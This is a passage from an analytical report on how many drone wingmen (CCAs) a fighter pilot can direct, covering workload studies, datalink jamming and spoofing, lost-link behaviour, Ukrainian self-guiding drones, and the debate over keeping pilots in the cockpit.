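*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) comes much closer to the job of a lead pilot. Scielzo and Lin put 28 people, half of them military pilots and half with little or no flying experience, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs. In each of four missions, lasting up to 15 minutes, participants had to tell real air-defence targets from decoys. Each possible target had a confidence score based on the CCAs' combined sensor data, but the scores were sometimes misleading. In two missions, participants also had to steer around fishing boats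 that turned hostile.

In one of the missions with hostile boats, people who reported a higher workload identified fewer targets and decoys correctly (a correlation of −0.45). The software's first three recommendations were also wrong there, so participants had to avoid the boats while working out when to ignore the software. Scielzo and Lin found no significant link between workload and performance in the other three missions. They attribute this mainly to how the data were distributed, but also suggest that the boats may not have been demanding enough.

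The experiment shows that people can direct four CCAs from a fighter cockpit in a simulator, at least for 15 minutes at a time. Everyone had four, so the results don't show whether three would have been easier or five too many. Both authors work for the simulation and training company CAE, which also paid for the research.

### The ratios the Air Force is considering

Lieutenant General Cropsey gave his warning about pilots drowning in data during a panel at a training and simulation conference in December 2026. Trevithick reports that Cropsey said operators in general already face a mental load that overwhelms them in real time. Cropsey said he wants CCAs to be like a phone, extremely complex inside but simple to use.

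This is one official's judgement, not a measurement of pilots at work. But Cropsey's organisation buys these aircraft, so he has little reason to exaggerate their problems. He wants technology to reduce the pilot's load but expects a person to go on making the lethal decisions, so he isn't arguing against having a human in the loop.

It is still unclear how many CCAs each pilot will direct. Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026) reports that the Air Force plans to pair two CCAs with each fighter, but that testing suggests pilots may be able to command more. Trevithick mentions earlier proposals for three to eight per fighter. These ratios don't determine how many aircraft each person directs. If two fighters fly with four CCAs, each pilot could direct two, or one could direct all four while the other concentrates on fighting.

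The fan-out formula can also be used to calculate the neglect time that a given ratio of aircraft to pilots requires. The table assumes that each interaction takes ten seconds and that the pilot does nothing else.

| CCAs per pilot | Neglect time needed without waiting | Neglect time needed with ten seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
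| 4 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 8 | 70 seconds | 140 seconds |

With eight CCAs and ten seconds of waiting, each jet would have to operate without the pilot for almost all of the 144-second approach from 40 nautical miles. This seems feasible if the jets are searching an area or carrying sensors along a planned route, but it is hard to combine with approving every shot separately. A pilot with two CCAs could approve each shot much more easily, although a close fight might still leave too little time.

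If each CCA adds missiles and sensors, an air force will want as many as it can afford, which adds to the pressure for more aircraft per pilot. A jet that waits for its pilot can still be useful, for example by passing on what its sensors detect. But Olsen and Wood warn that adding robots beyond the limit can make the whole team perform worse if the extra ones keep needing attention, so an eighth CCA could reduce what the other seven achieve.

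### Orders for whole tasks

Supporters of crewed-uncrewed teaming reply that pilots won't have to manage each jet closely. A pilot can tell a jet to patrol an area with one short order and may not need to give another for several minutes. This allows a longer neglect time and requires fewer interactions than directing every turn.

The flight in October 2026 tested this approach. An F-22 pilot gave what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives to a YFQ-44A, and software aboard the jet interpreted them. Stassis reports that the jet then manoeuvred and carried out simulated combat tasks. This was a step forward from the summer, when both American CCA designs flew alongside crewed fighters that weren't controlling them, as D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

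But the October flight involved only one CCA, and the formula gives a fan-out of one even when neglect time is zero, as when someone steers a drone continuously with a joystick. The flight therefore shows that the pilot's orders reached the jet and that its software could carry them out, but not how many more jets the pilot could have handled. The pilot never had to choose between two jets that needed help, or remember what one was doing after dealing with another.

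The Air Force hasn't disclosed which manoeuvres and combat tasks the drone performed, or given details of its software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. An order to fly to a point and circle there would test much less than an order to find and attack a moving enemy.

Other demonstrations have the same limit. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-hour flight in which one person on the ground controlled one YFQ-42A. Collins Aerospace, which makes the software, says it lets people manage the mission instead of continuously controlling the aircraft. If that was true for most of the flight, the operator had plenty of time to spare. Reporting how often the operator intervened, and for how long, would give a first estimate of the fan-out.

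A better test is to add aircraft one at a time until the team stops doing better, a point Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. The test measures what an air force wants to know, but it needs many runs with each number of aircraft because people and missions differ. They also suggest a shortcut: give someone far more robots than they could reasonably direct and count how many are active on average. Both methods suit simulators, where Cropsey wants the Air Force to make its mistakes before it risks any pilots. For a lead pilot, the test should also record how well the pilot flies and defends the crewed fighter, since someone could direct six CCAs very well but be shot down in the process.

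Pilots could also give one order to a whole group. If four jets can divide a task among themselves, the pilot can treat them as one unit, and a fan-out of 7 could mean seven groups instead of seven aircraft. But if two of the jets run into different problems that the group can't solve, the pilot has to deal with those jets individually and loses the time saved by grouping them.

Task-level orders also depend on trust, because a pilot who orders a patrol and then watches the jet fly every leg of it saves little attention. Scielzo and Lin warn that pilots may start to distrust and micromanage CCAs that don't perform as expected.

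### Simpler displays and a second crew member

Better cockpit equipment could shorten each interaction. Much of the work so far has used touchscreen tablets, including an October 2025 test in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for CCA. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons. For a February 2026 test, engineers replaced the tablet with software that ran on the F-22 itself.

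In July 2026, BAE Systems presented a prototype helmet that projects information onto the pilot's visor. The company says the helmet will pick out the most important information and let pilots command fleets of drones while looking outside the cockpit. According to Military Times, BAE hasn't said whether the helmet belongs to a particular programme or when it might enter service.

How much a display helps depends on which part of the interaction it shortens. Olsen and Wood found that when people directed several robots, giving the command was only a minor part of interaction time, so easier buttons alone would save little. A display that shows the pilot which jet needs help, what it was doing and why it has a problem could save much more. But it would have to leave out a lot of information, and the pilot will sometimes need some of it. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, participants could check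 a combined score by opening the sensor data from individual CCAs. Such checking is part of the reason for having a person there, but it makes each interaction longer.

The other way to give the CCAs more attention is to add a second crew member, as in China's two-seat J-20. In the earlier example, a pilot who spent half the time flying could direct only three jets. A second crew member with no other duties could direct seven, or four if ten seconds of waiting is included.

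A study by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo gives this idea some support. It looked at several people supervising independent robots together and found that specialisation was linked to performance. Its simulations also suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. For a two-seat fighter, this would mean giving the person in the back fewer jets than the formula allows, so they have some attention left when several need help at once.

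With a second person aboard, the two crew members have to tell each other what they are doing, and requests still queue up if the person in the back decides every shot alone. An air force also has to train another person and put them at risk in the same aircraft. The more immediate obstacle for the United States is that the F-22, which will be the first aircraft to direct CCAs, has only one seat. The Air Force is also considering the two-seat F-15E for this role, according to D'Urso.

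Busy single-seat pilots could instead pass some of their CCAs to someone else. Trevithick reports that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during missions. The person taking over would need time to learn what each CCA was doing, so the pilot would have to hand over control before becoming too busy to explain.

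## How the radio link between pilot and aircraft can be attacked

A lead pilot can't approve a CCA's shots, call it back or pass it to another operator unless the datalink works. CCAs also need links to each other to share targets. An enemy can jam these links, use them to find whoever is transmitting, or feed false information into them. Human approval makes some of these threats worse, but a team with no people in it would still be vulnerable to all three.

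### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a link uses, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Security of UAV data links*, the receivers aboard uncrewed aircraft are the most exposed. A radio signal that travels ten times as far arrives a hundred times weaker, so a jammer close to the aircraft can drown out a much more powerful transmitter far away.

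Radios can hop between frequencies to avoid jamming, but a jammer can cover the whole band at once or follow the hops. Because a jammer is a powerful transmitter, the other side can locate and attack it.

Requiring a human to approve every shot means that a jet that has lost its link can't fire, even when it has a perfect view of the enemy. But if one jet has the radar picture and another has the missile, jamming the link between them also prevents the shot, and removing the pilot wouldn't help.

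Requests for approval are easier to disrupt than messages between jets because they may include pictures, which take more data to send than the target's position and heading, which may be all another jet needs. Jamming that severely slows a link could therefore stop approvals while the jets can still work together.

### Finding the transmitter

Two receivers in different places can locate a transmitter by each measuring the direction its signal comes from and finding where the two lines of direction cross. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025) reports that Russian forces have concentrated on triangulating the hiding places of Ukrainian drone operators and then attacking them with artillery, glide bombs and other drones. Casualties among operators rose rapidly through the spring and summer of 2025.

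In a CCA team, radio messages can reveal the positions of both the crewed fighter, when the pilot sends orders, and the autonomous jets, when they reply. Autonomous jets also transmit when they share data, as does any aircraft with its radar on. Requiring human approval for each shot adds at least a request and an answer, although a pilot can approve four targets in one message. A jet that leaves with a complete plan and keeps its radio off avoids revealing itself by radio, but it can't share what it sees with its teammates.

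### False data and false orders

An enemy who can imitate a member of the team could order a jet home, or send it a false track that makes a friendly aircraft look hostile. Encryption and authentication make this hard, because the jet can reject any message that wasn't made with the team's secret key. They don't help if the enemy obtains the key, or if a genuine jet sends the others incorrect data.

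An enemy can send false orders because the jet accepts commands from outside. An air force could remove that danger by building a jet that accepts no orders after take-off, but then real orders to stop wouldn't work either. Teammates also share tracks, so an enemy can send false ones. A pilot who sees a false track may notice that something is wrong, or may approve an attack because of it. Both attacks can work without fooling the aircraft's own sensors and software, which is a separate problem.

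### One argument, two conclusions

Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), thinks datalinks are a good reason to keep building some crewed fighters. He makes this argument in RUSI's *Large, Crewed Sixth-Generation Aircraft Have Unique Value in the Indo-Pacific* (2025).

American and Chinese missiles increasingly fly farther than the aircraft or ship that launches them can see, so something else has to find the target and send its position over a link. Both countries are therefore concentrating their electronic warfare on breaking these links. A large fighter with its own sensors, weapons and jammers could carry on alone if the links failed, but CCAs depend on them because they spread that equipment across several small aircraft. Bronk thinks it is impossible to protect the links at all times, and that when they fail,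 none of the small aircraft can do its job.

He applies this mainly to the Indo-Pacific, where distances are huge and each aircraft matters more. He doubts that such large, expensive fighters make as much sense for air forces that focus on Europe or the Middle East.

Bronk objects to distributing equipment across a team, and that objection would hold even if no shot needed human approval. But to fight alone, the large fighter needs its own sensors and weapons, and someone or something aboard that can decide what to do with them. An uncrewed aircraft of the same size could carry the same equipment and, if its software were good enough, make the decisions too.

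The same worry about jamming can therefore lead to more autonomy. Bronk's earlier RUSI paper, *Next Generation Combat Aircraft* (2018), argued that uncrewed combat aircraft for a major war must be able to recognise threats, target them and release weapons automatically if an enemy jams their datalinks. He expected this to be politically and legally sensitive in peacetime.

Which conclusion is right depends mostly on how well the software can fight. In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), Browne, Harp and colleagues, who are US Air Force officers, don't think it will be good enough in the near term. One of them, Michael Byrnes, had argued in 2014 for air combat without pilots. They also reject the compromise of tethering autonomous jets to a nearby piloted aircraft, which they say is based on a misunderstanding of the problem. If they are right, the software can't adequately replace the pilot's help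 when a jet loses it. But if the software does prove good enough, autonomy could be a much cheaper answer to jamming than a fleet of very large crewed fighters.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

Ukraine provides the best evidence of what happens when a weapon no longer needs its radio link. Many drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera. The Russian army protects valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches its target.

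Newer drones can steer themselves over this last stretch. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks onto it, and software then keeps the target in view and flies the drone into it. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away is still outside the protected area, so it no longer needs the link by the time the link fails.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by the American think tank CSIS, reports that self-guidance raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the companies stand to gain from high figures.

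DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with a module costing about $70, though the data were preliminary.

How much self-guidance helps depends heavily on how often pilots succeed without it. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without self-guidance. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, published his own count in War on the Rocks. His team hit the intended target on 43% of its flights. The figure fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or electronic interference.

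A hit rate of 75% is five times 15%, but less than double Jajcay's 43%. A fair comparison would use similar crews and targets and treat refused missions the same way for both kinds of drone.

Self-guidance also fixes problems other than jamming. CSIS lists pilot error, hills and buildings that block the signal, and the difficulty of hitting a moving vehicle. Some of the improvement would probably remain if the link worked perfectly, because the software steers the last few hundred metres better than many pilots do.

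The newest test is from September 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry and the country's defence technology accelerator, Brave1, invited seven companies to try their modules under the same conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did.

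A module that hits half the time would have only an even chance of passing. If all seven modules were equally good, we would expect six to pass at a hit rate of about 76%. This fits the claims made in the interviews, but seven companies are a small sample, and the drones were not under fire.

The number of AI-guided hits had also grown tenfold since the start of the year, according to Brave1 and the ministry. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* gives the same figure for strikes. This increase shows that the army uses these drones much more, but not that each one hits more often. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that self-guidance spread from FPV drones in 2025 to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. These larger drones have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, according to RSIS (2026), a research school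 in Singapore.

But a Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press (2025) that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and bad at following vehicles over rough ground. DW describes reports that many HX-2 drones, made by the German company Helsing, crashed soon after take-off or weren't fit to fly during tests in 2025. Helsing disputes these reports.

Another solution replaces the drone's weak point, the radio, and leaves the pilot in control until impact. The drone trails a thin optical fibre and sends its signals through that, so there is no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now account for 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

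### Why a jet is not a large FPV drone

A combat jet can't trail a cable across hundreds of kilometres, so air forces must either protect the radio link or rely on software. The success of self-guiding drones is only partly relevant to that choice.

A person usually finds and selects the target before an FPV drone starts guiding itself. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026) quotes a National Guard programmer who calls this "task-level autonomy". The nearest equivalent in a CCA team is a missile that homes in on a target someone has already chosen. Ukraine's hit rates are good evidence that a weapon can finish an approved attack without a link, but they show little about whether a jet could choose the next target well.

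The software in a small drone also has an easier task than the software in a CCA. It follows a vehicle the pilot has just pointed out, usually from about a kilometre away or less, for the few seconds until impact. A CCA may have to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones at 40 nautical miles.

The drone's flight ends when it hits something, whereas a CCA has to fly home through airspace full of friendly aircraft, possibly with missiles left. European Security & Defence (2025) explains that the US Air Force considers CCAs "attritable" but not "expendable", meaning that it accepts some losses if the benefit is large enough but expects to reuse the aircraft routinely.

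### What a jet can do when the link fails

An air force has to decide before take-off what a jet will do if it loses contact. Suppose a jammer cuts off four CCAs, and the lead pilot has approved a target for only one of them. Each jet's software could work through these questions:

1. Has the link been silent long enough to count as lost? If not, the jet keeps flying and listens for a signal.
2. Did a person approve an attack before the link failed, and does that approval still apply? If so, the jet may continue.
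3. If not, may the jet choose its own targets? If so, it fights on by itself.
4. If it may not, does it have enough fuel and a safe enough place to wait? If so, it holds there. Otherwise it returns to base.

An air force can also simplify the rules, for example by sending every jet home as soon as the link fails. In the example, the four behaviours have very different results:

| Behaviour | Jets that can still attack | Main cost to the team | Control that people lose |
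|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | None | All four jets leave the fight | Nobody can redirect the jets, but none attacks |
| Hold and wait | None until the link recovers | Time, fuel and exposure to attack | The same, for as long as the link is down |
| Continue an approved task | One | The other three can't use their missiles | Nobody can call off the approved attack |
| Choose new targets | All four | Little, if the software is good | Nobody decides whom the jets attack or can stop them |

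**Returning** home is the safest choice for people nearby, but it gives the enemy an easy defense. Forcing four jets home with a jammer helps the enemy as much in that battle as shooting them down, because jets that have flown four hours from Guam can't try again a few minutes later. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that small drones land or fly back to their starting point when jammed, depending on their programming.

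Holding works well if the jamming is brief or covers only a small area. A jet could also fly on until it gets past the jammer. CSIS describes a Ukrainian system with a "cruise control" mode that keeps the drone at the same height, speed and direction through a jammed area. A CCA doing this could fly deeper into enemy airspace with nobody able to warn it of a new threat.

**Continuing an approved task** means that a human has approved the shot, but the pilot can no longer withdraw that approval. In the earlier example, the jet fires 44 seconds after the pilot approves the target. If the link fails ten seconds after approval and the pilot then learns that the target is an airliner, the pilot cannot stop the attack during the remaining 34 seconds.

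Losing the link matters much less for an FPV drone that has locked onto its target than for a jet with permission to attack anything hostile in an area. CSIS reports that the drone's pilot can still make slight corrections after locking on if the link works, but the drone will hit within seconds anyway.

A time limit on approvals can reduce the danger. If approvals expire 60 seconds after the last contact, the jet in the example can still fire, but a jet that needs 90 seconds to reach its target can't. A shorter limit protects more people from outdated decisions but makes the enemy's jamming more effective. The pilot should also approve less when the link is unreliable, because they may be unable to revoke any approval they give.

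**Choosing new targets** when the link is lost preserves the most firepower but takes the human out of the loop. It also lets the enemy decide when that happens, by switching on a jammer. A friendly unit could also jam the link by mistake, leaving the air force without control over what its jets target. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, quoted by CSIS, says Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

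UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) quotes an expert who expects drones to search for targets alone after losing contact, but only once an operator has guided them to the right area. He warns that a drone that has flown 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault and threaten friendly forces or civilians. Someone with a working link to the drone might be able to stop it.

The Air and Space Power Centre (2025), part of the Australian air force, classes the MQ-28 and its American counterparts as human-on-the-loop systems, with a human mission commander directing the team. That description is accurate only while the commander can communicate with the aircraft. If the radio link is lost, people control the aircraft only through the instructions it already has.

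### Protecting the link

One way to avoid this choice is to make the link harder to break. The Mitchell Institute, where Penney works, suggests relying less on long-range communications. Its *Disconnected by Design* proposes giving each formation its own local network, so that it could keep fighting after losing contact with distant headquarters.

Short links are much harder to jam than long ones. If the lead pilot is 20 kilometres from a CCA and a jammer of equal power is 200 kilometres away, the pilot's signal arrives a hundred times stronger than the jammer's. Directional antennas also help because they concentrate the signal on the other aircraft and pick up less noise from other directions. An enemy outside the narrow beam is also less likely to detect the signal.

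But a jammer would cancel out the advantage of distance if it had a hundred times the power or got as close to the CCAs as the pilot is. The antennas also have to keep pointing at each other while both aircraft manoeuvre, which is hardest in a close fight. And the lead pilot has to stay near the CCAs, where the enemy can attack the crewed fighter.

A relay can pass messages between aircraft that are too far apart or have a hill between them. The pilot can then stay farther back, but the relay transmits too, and if the enemy destroys the relay and there is no other route, the team loses the link. CSIS notes that relays in Ukraine aren't always available or reliable. Satellites in low orbit can also carry the link, and IISS (2026), a British research institute, expects more drones to use them as the equipment gets smaller and cheaper.

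Brief transmissions give the enemy less time to detect a signal and locate its source. However, they suit short orders better than pictures, and they delay any order to stop. If the jets exchange messages only every 30 seconds, a pilot who changes their mind just after one exchange has to wait almost 30 seconds for the next, about two-thirds of the time between approval and firing in the example. A jet that receives nothing in the meantime can't distinguish between jamming and a pilot who hasn't sent a message.

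## What a crewed aircraft adds to the team and what it costs

Staying close to the CCAs protects the radio link but exposes the lead pilot to enemy missiles, and some critics think the cockpit is the team's weak point.

### What a cockpit costs

A cockpit makes an aircraft bigger. According to *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024), the cockpit sets a minimum width for the front of the fuselage, and that width sets a minimum length and weight for an aircraft that flies near the speed of sound.

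They also give a designers' rule of thumb that a subsonic aircraft making only gentle turns needs half the empty weight and half the engine thrust of a supersonic fighter to carry the same weapons the same distance. These reductions come from giving up speed and hard turns, which a crewed aircraft could also do, and not from removing the pilot. An aircraft that sustains turns at 7 to 9 g needs a heavier structure and a larger wing whether or not anyone is aboard.

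The pilot's body also limits how hard a jet can turn. Trained pilots can withstand about 9 g briefly, and far less when the force pushes blood towards the head. An uncrewed fighter could turn harder, like the one in Thirtyacre's simulator that pulled 11 g, but it would need a stronger airframe. Removing the pilot therefore lets designers build a lighter jet or a more agile one, but they can't get the full benefit of both.

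CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* reports Kendall's estimate that a CCA would cost $25–30 million, roughly a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter, but the two are very different aircraft. When experts in the Mitchell Institute's wargames outlined uncrewed jets that could fly supersonically and turn like fighters, they priced them above $40 million, close to the cost of a crewed fighter.

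Fatigue limits how long a pilot can fly. The uncrewed RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft, can stay up for more than 30 hours, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Shifting Role of Human Pilots in the Future of Air Warfare*. Combat jets usually run out of fuel long before that. A jet with a range of 3,000 nautical miles, flying at 450 knots, has to land after less than seven hours, and a pilot can manage a flight of that length.

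In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014) put the cost of a fighter pilot at $2.6 million, less than 2% of the $148 million he gives for an F-22. But pilots also have to keep practicing. Gunzinger and colleagues say this practice accounts for most of the hours crewed aircraft fly, so manufacturers have to build them to last thousands of flights. Software doesn't lose proficiency while a jet is in storage. Byrnes contrasts this with US budget cuts that grounded 17 squadrons and did lasting damage to their readiness. Still, the people who launch, repair and direct uncrewed jets need practice too, so an air force can't keep the whole fleet in storage.

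If a pilot ejects over enemy territory, the air force may send other crews to attempt a rescue, and the enemy may capture the pilot first. A downed CCA needs no rescue. Protecting the pilot also affects tactics. In the wargames, planners sent uncrewed jets ahead to draw enemy fire so that the crewed fighters could follow at lower risk. They might have protected an expensive uncrewed aircraft similarly, but losing it wouldn't have killed anyone.

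### Moving the person somewhere else

Most of these costs shrink or disappear if the person directs the CCAs from the ground. A large aircraft farther back removes fewer of them:

| Cost of a lead pilot in a fighter | Person on the ground | Person in a large aircraft farther back |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit and g limit in the fighting aircraft | Disappear | Disappear |
| Flying hours for practice | Disappear for the operator | Remain for the large aircraft's crew |
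| Death, capture and rescue | Less likely, but the enemy can attack the control station | Less likely, but one loss can kill a whole crew |
| Tactics that protect the pilot | Mostly disappear from the formation | The team has to protect the large aircraft |
| Decision delay and limited attention | Remain | Remain, though a larger crew can share the work |

The drawback is a longer radio link. Gunzinger and colleagues expect the E-7, a radar aircraft that can also direct other aircraft, to stay 600 to 800 nautical miles from the Taiwan Strait. The Earth's curvature blocks direct radio contact between two aircraft at 35,000 feet when they are more than about 460 nautical miles apart, so the E-7 would need a relay or a satellite to reach CCAs over the strait. China has also developed the PL-17, a missile with an estimated range of 215 nautical miles, specifically to shoot down aircraft like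 the E-7.

Ground operators can be vulnerable too. In *Logistics While Under Attack*, Gunzinger (2025) says that China can strike every base in the Indo-Pacific that US forces depend on. Operators in the continental United States would be much safer, but their orders would have to cross the Pacific.

### Losing the lead aircraft

Suppose two fighters each direct four CCAs, and the enemy shoots one fighter down. Its four CCAs have to detect the loss, but a silent radio could also mean jamming. If they wait 30 seconds before treating the fighter as lost, nobody directs them for at least that long. They then need a new leader, and the air force must have decided before take-off who that can be, or an enemy could pretend to be the replacement.

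The other pilot is the obvious choice to take over, and now has eight jets. By the fan-out formula, with ten seconds per interaction and no waiting, each jet must operate for 70 seconds without attention, up from 30. The pilot also has to learn what four unfamiliar jets are doing, probably while the enemy who shot down the first fighter is still nearby.

Software can help with this handover. Gunzinger and colleagues expect CCAs to share their locations, fuel and weapons status across the formation. But the jets can't pass on anything the first pilot never entered into the system, such as a suspicion that one of the targets was an airliner.

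The air force also needs a rule for shots the lost pilot had already approved. If the approvals stand, the jets can still fire, but the new leader may not know why the first pilot chose those targets. If the new leader has to confirm each one, the team loses time when it already has little to spare.

Handing the jets to a command centre would spare the surviving pilot from having to control them, if the long-distance link works. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) recommends that the Air Force prepare contingency plans for CCAs that lose communications. Those plans would have to cover the loss of the leader as well as the jamming of its communications.

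Moving the leader out of the fighter makes losing the leader less likely, but the loss could affect more uncrewed aircraft at once. One plan in the Mitchell Institute's 2023 wargame had only two E-7s in the air to direct well over a hundred uncrewed aircraft. If the enemy shot down one E-7, the other might have to take over dozens of uncrewed aircraft.

### Byrnes's case for a machine pilot

Michael Byrnes, then a US Air Force captain, made the fullest early case for replacing the fighter pilot altogether. His paper "Nightfall" starts from Boyd's cycle and treats every step as information processing. People need 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to something simple, and he says a machine could make millions of corrections in that time. He expects machines to become better than people at every step, so that a human pilot could never beat one in a direct contest.

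Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft, the FQ-X. It is small, fast and light, and carbon-nanotube materials make it strong enough for very hard turns. Its skin contains metamaterials, which can bend radar waves around an object instead of reflecting them. Commercial graphics processors analyse what its radar and cameras detect.

The FQ-X uses its stealth to avoid the enemy's missiles, then closes to gun range and outmanoeuvres the crewed fighter. Once it has clearance to engage, it fires an explosive round into a critical part, such as an engine compressor. Two rounds would cost $20, while an AIM-9X short-range missile costs about $300,000. Each FQ-X also shares what it learns. If the enemy destroys one, the others could still learn from its last moments and avoid the same mistake, whereas an air force that loses a veteran pilot has to start again with a rookie.

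Byrnes concludes that treating such aircraft only as helpers for crewed fighters would be a mistake. A rival that built such aircraft first could defeat the crewed fighters and then attack the tankers and transports those fighters protect. He asks why any country would still want a crewed sixth-generation fighter, even at the same price.

Byrnes's argument about reaction time is convincing for a gunfight, but the FQ-X would first have to get close enough, which depends on stealth materials that researchers had demonstrated only in experiments. He says the aircraft would be cheaper than a modern fighter but doesn't estimate its price. His main evidence that software can fly this way is a 2008 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a program learned basic fighter manoeuvres by itself. The sample flight path he reproduces is only a few metres across, and he accepts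 that real combat would require more sophisticated software.

Byrnes argues against a pilot in the cockpit, but he leaves room for a human to approve some shots. He divides an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and suggests a different level of autonomy for each phase. The jet could keep its radio silent and contact its operator only when a moral question outweighs the risk of being detected. Alternatively, it could fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but need the operator's consent to kill a person.

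In a sequel, *Dark Horizon*, Byrnes (2015) argued that autonomous aircraft can't reach their potential if air forces confine them to supporting pilots. He blamed the Air Force's culture as well as its technology choices. Many of the 114 drone pilots and sensor operators he surveyed felt the service treated them unfairly. But he had no comparison group from crewed aircraft, and unfair treatment of drone crews wouldn't show that fighters can do without pilots. By 2025 Byrnes had co-written a much more sceptical article about autonomous jets.

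### Musk, Allvin and the next crewed fighter

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Elon Musk has said for years that the age of crewed combat aircraft is over, including to an audience of air combat professionals in 2020. In late 2024, while advising President-elect Donald Trump, he suggested scrapping the F-35 in favour of autonomous aircraft.

When asked about these comments on 7 December 2024, General Allvin said the future lay in the most effective combination of humans and machines. He also suggested that an all-autonomous force would make war "too easy". His second point is about when countries choose to fight, so it could be right even if autonomous aircraft fought better.

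Other officers doubted the technology. Brigadier General Douglas Wickert, who commanded the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, said fully robotic warfare could be years, decades or even "centuries away". This range is too wide to help anyone decide whether to buy a crewed fighter. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, an F-35 test pilot, said more autonomy wouldn't change the pilot's job but "just might change your location", and that he wanted a human to be responsible when lives are at stake. On this point he is closer to Byrnes than to people who insist on a pilot in the cockpit.

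The Air Force was unsure whether to build another crewed fighter. According to CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, the service began re-evaluating its sixth-generation aircraft in July 2024 and in December left the decision to the incoming Trump administration. The F-47, announced in March 2025, will have a pilot. Georgetown Security Studies Review interprets this as recognition that air superiority requires pilots. The government may also have chosen a crewed fighter in case the software takes longer to develop than expected.

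By 2026 some manufacturers' aircraft no longer needed a crewed leader for every flight, as Anduril showed in tests with a ground operator. An optional cockpit, like the one BAE Systems proposes for the Tempest, lets an air force postpone deciding whether to carry a pilot, but it gives up some of the size and weight savings of having no cockpit.

### What a pilot on the spot can do

A lead pilot is most useful when the team loses contact with headquarters. In CSIS's comparison, a pilot directing CCAs from a cockpit can respond faster to sudden changes, while a command centre has a wider view of the war and can send aircraft where they are needed most.

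In one of its examples, F-35s and CCAs are hunting enemy aircraft when the command centre learns that a squadron of stealthy enemy fighters is about to attack an important support aircraft hundreds of miles away. The lead pilot might never have noticed this threat. If the centre can take control of the CCAs, it can send them to help, though this puts the F-35s in more danger. If jamming cuts off the centre, the pilot can still redirect the CCAs, guided by the commander's aims for the mission.

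This works only if the pilot's own link to the CCAs survives. Some participants in the 2023 wargame thought a reliable 50-mile link would be enough for most jets in a formation, as long as one or two could communicate over longer distances. An uncrewed aircraft could maintain the same short links, but then nobody in the formation could approve a new target.

In July 2025, an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat training exercise, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review.

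A pilot who is close enough can also look out of the cockpit and recognise an airliner that the software has mistaken for an enemy aircraft. But planners in the 2023 wargame usually kept the CCAs apart from the crewed fighters, and a pilot 50 miles from a target sees it only on a screen. The fighter's radar can still provide a second check on the target's identity, although an uncrewed aircraft could carry that radar too.

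### What the Mitchell Institute's wargames tested

The July 2023 wargame was set in a war over Taiwan in 2030. Operators, engineers and planners from the Air Force and industry formed three US teams, and China experts played the opponent. The US teams could choose from existing fighters, MQ-9 drones and ten hypothetical CCA designs. They had to assume that jamming would badly disrupt long-distance communications near the Taiwan Strait.

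All three teams sent CCAs in first. They requested 562 for the first two days, including 402 of an expendable type that carries two air-to-air missiles. Gunzinger concluded that the Air Force will need thousands of CCAs, far more than the 500 it now aims to have by 2032 (Defense One, 2024).

The team responsible for attacking Chinese fighters and radar aircraft planned an opening wave of 110 expendable CCAs and 30 electronic-warfare drones to confuse the defences, draw fire and find targets. F-22s and F-35s would follow in a second wave, with two CCAs for each fighter.

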